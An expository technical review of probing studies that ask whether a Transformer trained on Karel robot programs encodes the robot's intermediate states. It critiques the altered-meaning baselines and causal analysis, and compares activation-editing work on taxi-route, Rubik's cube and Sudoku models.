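| One before the current state | 85.6% | 82.5% |
| Current state | 82.3% | 63.8% |
| One step ahead | 79.2% | 56.7% |
| Two steps ahead | 77.3% | 53.9% |

The score falls by only 3.1 points for the state one before the current one, which is the last state the program has reached. The probe therefore doesn't need the finishing grids to recover where the robot is after the instructions the model has read. This rules out the destination as the main source of the high scores for past states.

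The score for the current state falls by 18.5 points. Jin and Rinard attribute the lower scores mainly to the missing finishing grids, but the switch to reference programs matters too. The next instruction is now random, and the blank grids give no clue about it. Suppose a probe read the last state reached with a score of 82.5% and then predicted no change. A random instruction leaves the facing unchanged 60% of the time and the offset at least 80% of the time. If the obstacle answer stayed the same 90% of the time, the probe would score about

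0.825 × (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 62%

This is close to the actual 63.8%. The model may therefore represent the last state about as well as before but have no way to predict what comes next.

Jin and Rinard also repeated the tests with altered meanings for the instructions. The table shows how far semantic content drops when left and right swap meanings (flip) and when all five instructions change meaning (adversarial).

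| Probe | Last state reached: flip | Last state reached: adversarial | Current state: flip | Current state: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.7 | 9.1 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| One hidden layer | 0.3 | 15.1 | 0.1 | 12.2 |
| Two hidden layers | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 12.5 |

The adversarial drop persists for every probe, and over the second half of training it grows with the model's generative accuracy. Jin and Rinard take this as strong evidence that the model's representations follow the original meanings. That conclusion depends on the adversarial states being inherently no harder to predict than the original ones, an assumption Jin and Rinard later questioned.

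Without the finishing grids, the drop under flip nearly vanishes. With them visible, it was 5.9 points for the linear probe on the current state. Part of that drop probably came from the grids themselves, which help a probe more with the true states than with the mirrored ones. Without the grids, the probes with hidden layers read the mirrored states about as accurately as the true ones, with a difference of at most 0.3 points. The scores still do not show whether these probes mirror the true state or execute a record of the instructions.

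The linear probe gives slightly better evidence, because it cannot easily reflect the robot's facing. Its small drop under flip grew with the model's accuracy for all five states Jin and Rinard tested. For the last state reached, they also report its drop on facing alone, by depth:

| Depth | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 21.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 20.1 |
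| 5 | 3.1 | 16.1 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 4.3 |

Both drops are smaller at depth 6 than at depth 5 and keep shrinking after that. If the model recalled true states from training, both should jump at depth 6, where recall first becomes possible. Jin and Rinard found a similar pattern under flip when the finishing grids were visible. These results count against recall as the source of the drops, but the drops under flip are small at every depth, at most about three points for facing and less than one point for the offset and obstacles.

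## Was changing the instructions' meanings a fair test?

In the causal follow-up, Jin and Rinard identify two problems with their own test. The model had seen finishing grids produced by the original meanings, which gives a probe for the original states an unfair advantage. The adversarial meanings also make harmless marker instructions turn the robot, which could make the altered states harder for any probe to predict. Either problem could lower the score even if the model had learned nothing about what the instructions do. Jin and Rinard redesign the test to avoid both, and probes still predict the original states more accurately than the altered ones. The exception is swapping left and right, which makes no measurable difference.

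### Why the earlier drops are hard to interpret

The finishing grids help a probe predict where a correct program ends when the instructions keep their original meanings. They help little when the meanings are altered, because the same program then usually ends somewhere else.

The model's own programs cause a similar problem. They are mostly correct under the original meanings and fairly short, so they probably contain few wasted moves into obstacles. A probe for the original states can then rely on most moves succeeding. Under altered meanings, the same program sends the robot along a route unrelated to the specification, where it runs into obstacles by chance.

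Neither problem arises in the 2024 study's experiment with blank finishing grids and reference programs. The drop under flip almost disappeared there, while the adversarial drop remained. But the adversarial drop is the one the criticism about difficulty applies to. A probe that works from a record of the instructions can skip the marker instructions, which make up two fifths of a random program, under the original meanings but can't skip any instructions under the adversarial ones.

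The adversarial meanings also make the robot's facing less predictable. After one random instruction, the best guess about the facing is right 60% of the time under the original meanings and 40% under the adversarial ones. After two, the figures are 44% and 36%. The linear probe lost 25 points on facing at depth 2 with blank grids, so this difference doesn't obviously explain the whole drop. But guessing accuracy is only a rough measure of how hard the rules are for a probe to learn, so it is unclear how much of the drop would remain in a fair comparison.

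Some of the reassignments in the 2023 study kept the number of turning instructions at two, but the finishing grids were visible in those tests. No earlier experiment kept that number at two and hid the finishing grids while changing the meanings of more than left and right.

### A causal diagram of the text

The redesign starts from a structural causal model, a diagram of how some data came about. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a rule for computing it from the variables that point to it. Jin's doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (2024), supervised by Rinard, presents this approach and the earlier test with alternative meanings as its two new techniques. It applies both to the same robot task, so it doesn't extend the evidence to another kind of text.

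In the diagram for Karel, no arrows point to the starting grid or the instructions, because the generator chooses both at random. Two arrows point to each later state, one from the state before and one from the instruction that has just run. For a program of four instructions, the text includes the starting grid *s*<sub>0</sub>, the finishing grid *s*<sub>4</sub> and the instructions. It omits the states *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and *s*<sub>3</sub>, which are the latent variables. The semantics of Karel are the rules attached to the arrows, so changing what the instructions mean changes the rules but not the diagram.

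For the new test, Jin and Rinard feed the model random programs of 1 to 15 instructions. In each specification, they replace the finishing grid with a copy of the starting grid. Nothing in this text depends on what the instructions mean, so it cannot favor one set of meanings over another. The repeated grid suggests, usually wrongly, that the program has no visible effect. This may lower the probes' accuracy, but the misleading hint is the same whichever meanings a probe has to learn.

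The language model seems to be the one from the 2024 study. It has the same architecture, amount of training and final generative accuracy (92.4%).

### Bound and free states

Even a very large set of training texts may not be enough to establish what happens in the middle of a program. A language could, for example, delay the first five instructions until the sixth, when all six take effect at once, and then run each later instruction normally. If every training program has at least six instructions, this language would produce the same finishing grids as real Karel. The two would differ only in the first five states, which the texts never show.

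Jin and Rinard base a general definition of free and bound latent states on this kind of disagreement. They consider every loop-free causal model over the same variables and keep those that would have generated the training data. For a given starting grid and program, a latent state is free if two of the remaining models give it different values, and bound if they all give it the same value, in which case the training data fully determine it.

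In practice, states at depths 6 to 10 count as bound, because a training program can end there and show the result. States at depths 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 count as free.

This split is looser than the definition. It assumes that the model saw every combination of starting grid and program during training, which is impossible because the training set contains only a small share of the longer programs. The causal models are so unrestricted that one could give any result for a combination missing from the training data, so strictly speaking, most states at depths 6 to 10 are free as well. The split is better understood as separating depths where training programs end from depths where they don't.

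The paper is also inconsistent about the training set. It first gives the programs' lengths as 6 to 10 instructions and later as 5 to 9. Only the first range fits the depths it lists as bound, because with 5 to 9, depth 5 would be bound and depth 10 free. The first range also matches the 2024 study. The paper gives the number of training samples as 1 million, but six passes over that many texts of at least 640 tokens would take more than 3.8 billion tokens, and the model trained on 2.5 billion. The 2024 study's figure of 500,000 is more plausible.

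Since a probe can learn from either group of states and face a test on either group, there are four measurements:

| Probe learns from | Probe's test | Jin and Rinard's name |
|---|---|---|
| bound states | bound states | deductive knowledge |
| free states | free states | inductive knowledge |
| bound states | free states | inductive bias |
| free states | bound states | deductive bias |

Training the probe on one group and testing it on the other shows whether the model encodes both groups in a similar way. Suppose the model recalled the states at depths 6 to 10 from training, worked out the earlier states, and stored the two groups in different forms. A probe trained only on the deeper states would then read the earlier ones poorly.

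### The effect that matters

Jin and Rinard explain what they want to measure with the example of employees who bring umbrellas to work. Rain affects their choice directly, when they look out of the window, and indirectly, through the weather forecast. The forecast is a mediator, which means it passes on some of the weather's influence. To find out how much, one would compare ordinary rainy days with rainy days on which someone forces the station to forecast sun. If 90% of employees bring umbrellas on the ordinary days and 50% when the forecast is changed, the forecast accounts for 40 percentage points.

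Some employees also oversleep and rush out without checking the forecast. Oversleeping changes how much the forecast matters but doesn't transmit any of the weather's influence. Such a variable is called a moderator.

In the Karel experiment, the rules of the language affect a probe's accuracy by shaping the text that trains the language model, the answers that train the probe, and the answers that test it. Only the first effect is evidence of what the language model has learned. Isolating it requires training a second language model on text generated with altered rules, then training and testing a probe for the original states on each model and comparing the scores.

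Write *K* for Karel's real rules and *K*′ for the altered ones. Let acc(*X*, *Y*) be the expected accuracy when the language model learns from text made with rules *X* and the probe learns and faces its test on states computed with rules *Y*. There are four combinations:

| | Probe for original states | Probe for altered states |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on original rules | *a* = acc(*K*, *K*) | *b* = acc(*K*, *K*′) |
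| Language model trained on altered rules | *c* = acc(*K*′, *K*) | *d* = acc(*K*′, *K*′) |

Jin and Rinard want to measure *a* − *c*, the accuracy that a probe for the original states gains because the language model learned from real Karel text. The corresponding effect for the altered rules is *d* − *b*. Measuring either effect requires a second language model, which would take about eight more days to train in this case but would be far too expensive for the largest models. Training a second probe takes much less compute, so they measure *a* − *b* instead.

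### When a second probe is enough

Jin and Rinard call *K*′ a valid baseline if it meets two conditions:

*d* ≥ *a*

*b* ≥ *c*

The condition *d* ≥ *a* requires the altered states to be at least as easy to read as the original ones when each language model has learned the rules the probe tests for. The condition *b* ≥ *c* requires the same when the language model has learned the other rules. Their proposition is that if *K*′ is a valid baseline and *a* − *b* is positive, then *a* − *c* and *d* − *b* are both positive.

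The proof takes two lines. Subtracting a smaller number leaves more, so *b* ≥ *c* gives

*a* − *c* ≥ *a* − *b* > 0

Starting from a larger number also leaves more, so *d* ≥ *a* gives

*d* − *b* ≥ *a* − *b* > 0

Both effects are therefore at least as large as the gap between the two probes' scores. If the probe for the original states scores 60% and the probe for the altered states scores 50%, at least 10 of the 60 points come from learning from real Karel text.

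The paper's proof goes further than this and contains a mistake. It correctly shows that *a* − *c* ≤ *d* − *c*, but then treats *d* − *c* as if it were *d* − *b* and concludes that *a* − *c* can never be larger than *d* − *b*. If *a* = 60, *b* = 50, *c* = 40 and *d* = 65, both conditions hold, but *a* − *c* is 20 and *d* − *b* is only 15. The proposition still stands because it doesn't need the faulty step.

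The adversarial meanings probably fail the condition *d* ≥ *a*. Even with a language model trained on adversarial text, a probe would have to track a robot that turns twice as often, so it might well score below *a*. A gap between *a* and *b* could then arise entirely because the altered states are harder to probe.

### Does symmetry guarantee the conditions?

For the main test, Jin and Rinard leave the marker instructions unchanged and rotate the meanings of the other three. They say the conditions hold because the original and altered rules are "clearly symmetric" for a language model. One condition does hold, but the other does not necessarily follow from this symmetry.

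The symmetry comes from renaming. If the altered rules exchange `move` and `turnLeft`, the program `turnRight, turnLeft` has the same effect as `turnRight, move` in real Karel. Text made with the altered rules is therefore ordinary Karel text with the two names swapped. Random programs use all five names equally often, and a model's random starting weights don't systematically favor any name. Renaming the instructions in both the language model's training text and the probe's task therefore leaves the expected accuracy unchanged.

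If the altered rules only shuffle the five meanings, training a language model on them and probing it for the altered states repeats the original experiment with the instructions renamed, so *a* = *d*.

The mismatched cases, *b* and *c*, need more care. In *c*, the language model has learned the altered rules and the probe is looking for the original states. Renaming the instructions so that the language model's rules become the original ones also changes the probe's task, which becomes the reverse of the alteration. Reversing a swap gives the same swap, so *b* = *c* and both conditions hold exactly. Reversing a three-way rotation gives a different rotation:

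| Instruction in the program | Rotation in the main test | Reverse rotation |
|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | move | turn right |
| `move` | turn right | turn left |

For the main test, *b* ≥ *c* therefore requires the states under the rotation to be at least as easy to read from the real model as the states under the reverse rotation. Jin and Rinard could check this by training one more set of probes, but they don't report results for the reverse rotation.

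The gap in the argument is harmless. By the same renaming, *b* is also the accuracy one would get by training a language model on text made with the reverse rotation and probing it for the original states. The difference *a* − *b* is therefore the effect that Jin and Rinard want to measure, except that the comparison is with this model. A positive difference still means that learning from real Karel text made the real states easier to read.

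They also ran the test with the simple swap of `move` and `turnLeft`, for which the symmetry is exact. The gaps were nearly identical to those in the main test. However, these symmetries apply to average accuracy over many training runs, and the experiments use only one trained language model.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the model?

By the end of training, the gap is above zero for all four measurements and all three probes. The table shows approximate results for the main test when the probe is trained and tested on the same group of states. The scores for the altered states come from subtraction.

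| States | Probe | Original states | Altered states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | one hidden layer | 48% | 36% | 12 |
| Bound | two hidden layers | 51% | 36% | 15 |
| Free | one hidden layer | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| Free | two hidden layers | 58% | 51% | 7 |

Jin and Rinard don't explain how they combine the three features into a single accuracy score, so these figures are not comparable with the 2024 study's figures for semantic content. They describe the gaps as significantly positive but give no p-values or margins of error.

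The researchers credit the gap to the language model's training. Some of the remaining 36% on bound states comes from lucky guesses, and some from information that a language model trained on the altered rules would also store, such as the starting grids and the list of instructions, so it would be wrong to credit that 36% to the probe. The gap excludes both sources and measures only the advantage of learning from text made with the real rules.

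On bound states, adding a second hidden layer to the probe improves the score for the original states by about three points and leaves the score for the altered ones unchanged. If the probes were just computing states from a record of the instructions, the larger probe should have improved both scores. The result on bound states therefore supports the view that the model state contains something specific to the real rules. On free states, the larger probe improves both scores, by about six points for the original states and three for the altered ones.

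The free states have higher scores but smaller gaps. Jin and Rinard take this as a warning that high accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a language model performs a task better. It is a good example of that problem, but the smaller gap doesn't show that the model knows less about free states. If all program lengths from 1 to 15 are equally common, about four fifths of the free states are at depths 1 to 5, where the robot has had little time to act. In about 12% of free states, compared with fewer than 0.2% of bound states, the program so far contains only marker instructions, so the original and altered states are identical.

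The gap is also positive when a probe is trained on bound states and tested on free ones. Jin and Rinard interpret this as evidence that the model's representations generalize to states that the training data do not determine. Pure recall is a less likely explanation, because what the probe learns to read at depths 6 to 10 is still useful at depths where no training program ends.

But the result doesn't show that the model learned real Karel rather than another set of rules that fits its training text. The delayed rules, under which nothing happens until the sixth instruction, would have produced the same text and therefore the same language model. In the notation above, *a* would equal *c*, and the effect would be zero whatever the model had learned. Comparing probe scores would not help, because a probe for the delayed states would probably score higher than one for the real states. Under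 the delayed rules, each of the first five states is the same as the starting state, which is easy to read from the prompt. The rotated rules produce different text, which makes the comparison fair, but the training text had therefore already ruled them out.

From this, Jin and Rinard conclude more generally that the method works only if the alternative would have changed the training text. In Karel, one can compute what the grids would look like if `move` meant "turn right". For parts of speech in English, they ask what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb, and there is no clear answer. Giving words random labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, leaves the text unchanged, so by this analysis it cannot isolate what the language model contributed.

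### How much depends on the probe?

In the causal analysis, a probe's design is a moderator. Like oversleeping in the umbrella example, it can change the size of the effect but is not a step in how the cause produces it. Jin and Rinard conclude that a positive gap with any one probe is enough, and that researchers don't need to limit themselves to simple probes.

This helps answer the worry that a powerful probe works out the states by itself, because both probes have the same power. But the size of the gap still depends on the probe, so a gap of 15 points doesn't measure how much the model has learned. A perfect probe would almost certainly get every state right under any rules, leaving no gap, and a very weak probe might also show no gap because it could read neither kind of state.

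Jin and Rinard tested this dependence by repeating the main test with the 2024 study's probe settings. These used a fifth as many examples, five times as many training steps, larger batches, and no dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorizing examples). All four gaps were still above zero by the end, though the two for deductive and inductive knowledge were slightly smaller. Jin and Rinard suggest that the larger batches and lack of dropout helped the probes get closer to the best possible solution. If so, better training narrowed those two gaps, as one would expect from the case of the perfect probe.

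Relying on any one positive result is also risky, because a researcher who tries enough probes and alternative rules will eventually find a positive gap by chance. This is not a serious concern for the main result, which holds across three probes and two sets of training settings.

### Why did exchanging left and right make no difference?

When Jin and Rinard swapped only `turnRight` and `turnLeft`, the gaps were "essentially noise, centered around 0". They attribute this to how similar the two sets of states are, since the altered route usually mirrors the original. They add that a positive result with one valid baseline is enough to accept their hypothesis, and that a negative result with one does not refute it.

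That is correct as far as the hypothesis goes, because the hypothesis is only that the model has learned something about the latent states. But the null result is still informative because the swap is exact, so the measured gap is the effect itself and not just a lower bound on it. On average, then, these probes would have read the real states about as easily from a language model trained on mirror-image Karel.

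The model must distinguish left turns from right turns, at least when it chooses instructions. If it confused them, it would choose the wrong turn about half the time and could not write correct programs for 92.4% of specifications. Swapping the meanings of the two turns therefore fails to detect knowledge that the model has. This is easy to explain for probes with hidden layers, which can convert most states into their mirror images. A linear probe can't do this for the direction the robot faces, so its null result suggests that it relies mainly on clues that are the same under both meanings, such as whether the robot has turned at all.

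The flip meanings in the 2024 study use the same swap. Jin and Rinard found clear drops for the current state when the finishing grids were visible, but drops of less than half a point when the grids were blank. The blank-grid experiment used random programs and an exact swap, so flip was already close to a valid baseline by the later standard. Its result was almost the same as that of the causal follow-up. Most of the original drop under flip therefore probably came from the finishing grids, and it should count as only weak evidence that the model tracks the robot. The linear probe's tiny drops with blank grids grew as the model improved, but an effect of less than one point would be hard to distinguish from noise in the later experiment.

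The positive evidence in the causal follow-up therefore comes from alterations that exchange moving with turning. A model with quite crude knowledge might show a gap in these tests. For example, it might have learned that `move` can change which space the robot occupies and that turns cannot, and kept a count of the moves so far. A probe could use this count to guess the real offset more accurately. If `turnLeft` moved the robot instead, the count would be much less useful. The gap would then be positive even though the model state did not contain the robot's position.

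Such a model would still have learned part of what the instructions mean, and from text that never showed the effect of a single instruction. It is harder to establish with these alterations whether the model also tracks the robot from space to space. Two of the five instructions can be swapped in ten ways, and swapping `putMarker` with `pickMarker` would not affect any of the three features. Jin and Rinard report two of the other nine swaps. The remaining seven would also be exact tests, but none of them isolates the difference between left and right. To isolate it, one could score the probes only on programs where an obstacle blocks either the real route or its mirror image but not both, because reflecting the robot's real state then usually gives the wrong answer.

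## How could the model track the robot, and does it use what it tracks?

The Karel experiments test whether a probe can read the robot's state from the model's activations. They do not show how the model computes the state or whether it uses the state to choose the next instruction.

If the model planned the whole program from the grids before writing anything, it would need only that plan and the number of instructions already written to produce the next one. A probe might still read the robot's position from the activations, because the grids and the plan determine it. But erasing the position from the activations would not change the program.

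Jin and Rinard's results cannot rule out a model that tracks the robot without using what it tracks, because the researchers never change the model's activations and watch what it writes. Their experiments with altered meanings change only the answers the probe learns to give. In the causal follow-up, they use "causal" for the way Karel's rules shape the training text and, through it, the model, not for an effect of the activations on the output. When MIT News asked whether the model uses its picture of the grid to solve the task, Rinard said the results are consistent with this but added that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question".

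### What the model has to compute

The robot's facing is the easier part to track. It depends only on the starting facing and the number of right turns minus the number of left turns, modulo four, so a model can find it by counting turns, regardless of their order.

Order does matter for position. The programs `turnRight, move` and `move, turnRight` leave the robot facing the same way but in different spaces. Its position is

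*p* = *p*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *c*<sub>*i*</sub> *u*(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>)

The sum runs over the `move` instructions so far. Here *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the robot's facing when it reaches the *i*-th `move`, *u*(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>) is one step in that direction, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the way is clear and 0 if an obstacle blocks it. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) makes the same distinction for navigation in general, between tracking a heading, which takes simple addition, and tracking a position, which requires rotating each step by the current heading.

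On open ground, two rounds of counting are enough to track the robot. Counting the turns before each `move` gives its direction. Counting the moves in each direction then gives the robot's position, as steps east minus steps west and steps north minus steps south. This method fails when there are obstacles, because whether a `move` succeeds depends on where the robot is, which depends on which earlier moves succeeded.

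The model also has five robots to track, one for each pair of grids in the specification. All five follow the same instructions, so they make the same net turn. On open ground they also take the same route relative to their starting directions. A model could save computation by tracking one shared route and correcting it for the obstacles in each grid. The Karel studies do not test whether it does.

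### Step by step, or by a shortcut?

The obvious way to track the robot is to update its state after every instruction. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so this takes at least one layer per instruction. The Karel model has 20 layers and its training programs have at most ten instructions, so there are at least two layers for each. The model could therefore track the robot step by step in principle, but a Transformer can also track the robot in fewer layers.

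Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a Transformer can track any machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the Transformer combines the effects of neighboring inputs, first in pairs, then in fours, then in eights. Ten instructions would take four rounds.

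On open ground, this works as follows for `turnRight, move, turnLeft, move`. The first pair of instructions takes the robot one space to its right and leaves it facing that way. The second pair takes it one space to its left and leaves it facing that way. If the robot starts out facing north, it faces east after the first pair, so its left is now north. The four instructions together therefore take it one space east and one space north, and it ends up facing north. In general, if one group of instructions shifts the robot by *a* and turns it by *r*, and the next shifts it by *b* and turns it by *s*, then together they

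shift it by *a* + rot<sub>*r*</sub>(*b*) and turn it by *r* + *s*

where rot<sub>*r*</sub> rotates a shift by the turn *r*. With obstacles, a group of instructions no longer has one fixed effect. The model would need to know its effect from each possible starting point, and an 8 by 8 grid has up to 64 × 4 = 256 combinations of space and facing.

Some machines allow even shorter methods. A counter that starts again after reaching a fixed number needs only one layer, which adds up the inputs and takes the remainder. The direction the robot faces is such a counter. For a walker on a line with a wall at each end, Liu and colleagues proved that two layers are enough, however long the line or the walk. The model can find the last time the walker was at a wall and count from there. In Transformers trained on this task, they found attention heads that picked out those moments.

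Karel's obstacles can be anywhere and change with every text, so the result for walls does not apply directly. Another of their examples, a walker on a circle that can advance or reverse direction, is closer to the robot's movement. The table shows the accuracy of the best of 20 training runs, on sequences of 100 steps.

| Task | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter modulo 4 | 95.1% | 92.3% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
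| Line of nine spaces with walls | 92.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Circle of four spaces, with reversing | 45.6% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |

A model with a single layer does far worse on the circle, where the order of the inputs matters, than on the counter. Individual runs also varied widely, so the method one trained model learns does not reliably predict what another will learn. With four layers, the median accuracy on the counter was only 64.2%.

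These shortcuts often fail on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues found that models trained to tell whether a count was odd or even did worse on counts they had rarely seen in training and on longer sequences. One could test for this in Karel by giving the model programs with an unusual number of turns in one direction, such as eight `turnRight` instructions. A model that counts turns might lose track of the facing, while one that updates the facing at each step should have no special difficulty. In the existing results, the best probe's steady accuracy on facing over the first six instructions weakly favors counting over step-by-step updating, but the probe itself could be doing the counting.

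In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Belinda Li, Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas looked for such procedures in language models they had trained to track three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. They found two mechanisms. Some models combined neighboring rearrangements in ever larger groups, as in Liu and colleagues' general construction. Others first computed parity, whether the rearrangements so far amount to an even or an odd number of swaps. Like the robot's facing, parity depends on a count and not on order, so the early layers can compute it for the whole sequence at once. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, and these models then used grouping to find the right one.

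Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. The order of the training data alone could determine which of the two mechanisms a model learned. The models that used only grouping tended to do better on longer sequences.

By analogy, the Karel model might count turns to work out which way the robot faces, and then combine moves in groups to work out its position. If so, some layers would hold the effects of short runs of instructions instead of the robot's positions, and averaging over the layers would hide this. The analogy is loose, because Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models on the correct state after every rearrangement, whereas the Karel model's training data contained no states from the middle of a program. They also leave open whether models use the same mechanisms for other tasks.

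### Editing the robot's facing

The most direct way to test whether the model uses the robot state it encodes is to change that state while the model is writing a program and check whether the next instruction suits the new state. Nobody has reported this experiment for Karel.

Suppose the robot starts at (0,0) facing north and has to finish at (1,1) facing north, with no obstacles nearby. The model has written `turnRight, move, turnLeft`, so the robot is at (1,0) facing north and needs one more `move`. The experimenter now edits the model's activations so that they encode the robot as facing a different direction.

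| Encoded facing | Next instruction that suits it |
|---|---|
| north (no edit) | `move` |
| east | `turnLeft` |
| west | `turnRight` |

If the two edits reliably produced opposite turns, that would show that the model's choice depends on the encoded facing. An edit that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern, and edits of the same size in random directions would provide a further check. The edit should rotate all five robots by the same quarter turn, because otherwise the five grids would require different instructions and no single instruction would be correct.

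A negative result would be harder to interpret. If the model still wrote `move`, it might not use the facing, the edit might have come too late in the network, or the model might have recovered the true facing from earlier tokens, which the edit did not change. The existing probes read an average over the layers, so they do not show where to make the edit. The experimenter would first have to train probes on single layers. The rest of the experiment would be easy to set up, because Jin and Rinard have released the code for generating the data and training the model.

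Researchers have made edits of this kind in other models. In the Othello study by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, changing the encoded board led the model to choose moves that fit the altered board.

### A model that follows taxi routes

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) is the most detailed study of this question in a navigation task. It examines a Transformer that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained in 2024 on simulated taxi rides through Manhattan. Each training text gave an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW", so the model never saw a map. The rides were random walks that ended at the destination.

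The trained model made legal moves 99% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map contained many impossible streets, and forced detours made the routes much worse. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the real map. Beckmann and colleagues examined the model's activations and reached a different conclusion.

The researchers first tested whether they could read the taxi's position from the model's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction in the space of activations. At layer 18 of 48, comparing new activations with these averages identified the taxi's current position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

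They then tested whether the model uses this information by changing the taxi's encoded position. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at one, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the layer 11 activations and added the other's. The model then made the right move for the new position in 93.0% of 200 test cases. It never made that move without an edit, and it did so in 8.0% of cases when they added a random intersection's direction instead. Across a much larger set of cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of the intersections they could test.

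To test how the model tracks its position, Beckmann and colleagues erased the encoded positions from the activations at earlier tokens, then tried to read the current position. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing information about the earlier moves instead left it at 99.0%. The model therefore seems to update a running position rather than recompute it from the list of moves. The syntactic record hypothesis raises a similar question about Karel, and the same method could be applied there by erasing either the robot's earlier states or the earlier instructions and comparing how much each lowers accuracy.

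The taxi's position determines which moves are legal, but not which of them lead towards the destination. For that, the model has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pair of directions in its activations that together encode the destination's bearing. The researchers could read the bearing from the compass with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the compass to a bearing of their choice, the taxi headed that way over the next 12 moves, also with a median error of 18.1°. When they removed the compass, at least 99.5% of moves remained legal, but the share of distant destinations the taxi reached fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random pair of directions had no such effect.

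### Why a good map still led to bad routes

If the model has an accurate map and uses it, something else must explain its impossible routes. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to errors about where the taxi is. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections mainly within 244 of its 1,600 dimensions, so the directions representing them overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, noise can strengthen the signal for another one, and the model then makes a move that would be legal there.

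Many such errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The harmful ones cluster in situations that were rare in training. The position signal was much weaker when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These situations made up 0.1% of the positions in ordinary rides but 5.4% in Vafa and colleagues' harder test, where they accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal move.

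Strengthening the correct position after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. With forced detours, the share of successful rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The improvement supports the explanation, although more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. A wrong Karel program is therefore not good evidence that the model lacks the robot's state or doesn't use it, since the model may have misread the state at a crucial moment.

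### Decoding and steering can come apart

Jin and Rinard mainly measure how accurately a probe reads the robot's state. In the taxi study, probe accuracy was a poor predictor of which directions affect the output. Beckmann and colleagues compared two ways of finding a direction for each intersection, using a smaller model trained on shortest routes.

| How they found the direction | Reads the position correctly | Edit produces the expected move |
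|---|---|---|
| Trained linear probe | 92.3% | 20.5% |
| Difference between averages | 53.9% | 35.5% |

Without an edit, the model made the expected move in 2.5% of cases. The probe read the position far better but was worse for steering the taxi, probably because a probe is trained to use anything that distinguishes one position from another, including numbers that later layers don't use. The best layers for reading and editing also differed. In the large model trained on random walks, layer 18 was best for reading and layer 11 for editing.

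On Karel, larger probes recover more information about the robot's state, but the model may not use the extra information when it generates an instruction. The probe that best reads which direction the robot faces may also be the wrong one for editing the model's representation of that direction, so experimenters should try several.

The taxi study also complicates the idea that a model's representations and skill develop together. Jin and Rinard write that the two emerge "in lockstep" in Karel. Beckmann and colleagues trained a model with narrower layers on random walks and repeated their measurements as it learned.

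| Training step | All legal moves identified | Position readable | Position edit works | Successful detour rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 8.8% | 32.6% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 71.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 66.7% | 59.5% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 88.1% | 77.0% |

The first three results columns give shares of intersections. A position counts as readable if the method identifies it at least 90% of the time, and an edit counts as working if it succeeds in more than half of cases.

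The model could distinguish legal from illegal moves long before its activations reliably identified individual intersections. The goal compass also developed early. After step 45,000, when the position could already be read at nearly every intersection, edits kept getting more effective and the model kept getting better at detours. These results come from one training run, and Beckmann and colleagues chose the layers that worked best at the end, so the position may have been easier to edit at other layers earlier in training. Even so, the run shows that the position can become readable and start to reliably steer the output at different times.

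Semantic content is a single score for three features, so it can hide similar differences in Karel. It also cannot show when the model began to rely on any of those features. An experimenter could test this for facing by repeating the facing edit on snapshots from different stages of training.

### Evidence from cubes and Sudoku

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained Transformers on scrambled Rubik's cubes followed by the moves that solve them. As with Karel, the text never showed the states between moves. They used linear probes to replace the encoded cube with another that was equally far from solved but shared no good next move with the original. They then checked whether the model's next move suited the replacement.

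The edits succeeded more often in models with additional training on predicting the state of the cube than in models trained only on moves. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the additional training makes models rely more on the encoded cube. But the probes were also less accurate on the models trained only on moves, so some of those edits may not have changed the encoded cube as intended. The Karel model also had no training on intermediate states, which makes it more like the models that were harder to steer.

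Work on Sudoku shows that the choice of what to probe for matters. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer Transformer on the steps of solved puzzles. Linear probes for the digit in each cell were right at most about 80% of the time, but probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. The model had organized the puzzle around its rules rather than its cells.

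Kniazev and Fijalkow then edited the activations to show the digit the model was about to place as already present in the target cell's row, column and box. The model's first choice changed in 99% of cases. When they made the edit at the third or fourth layer, about three quarters of the new choices were legal on the original board, so the edit had not simply broken the model.

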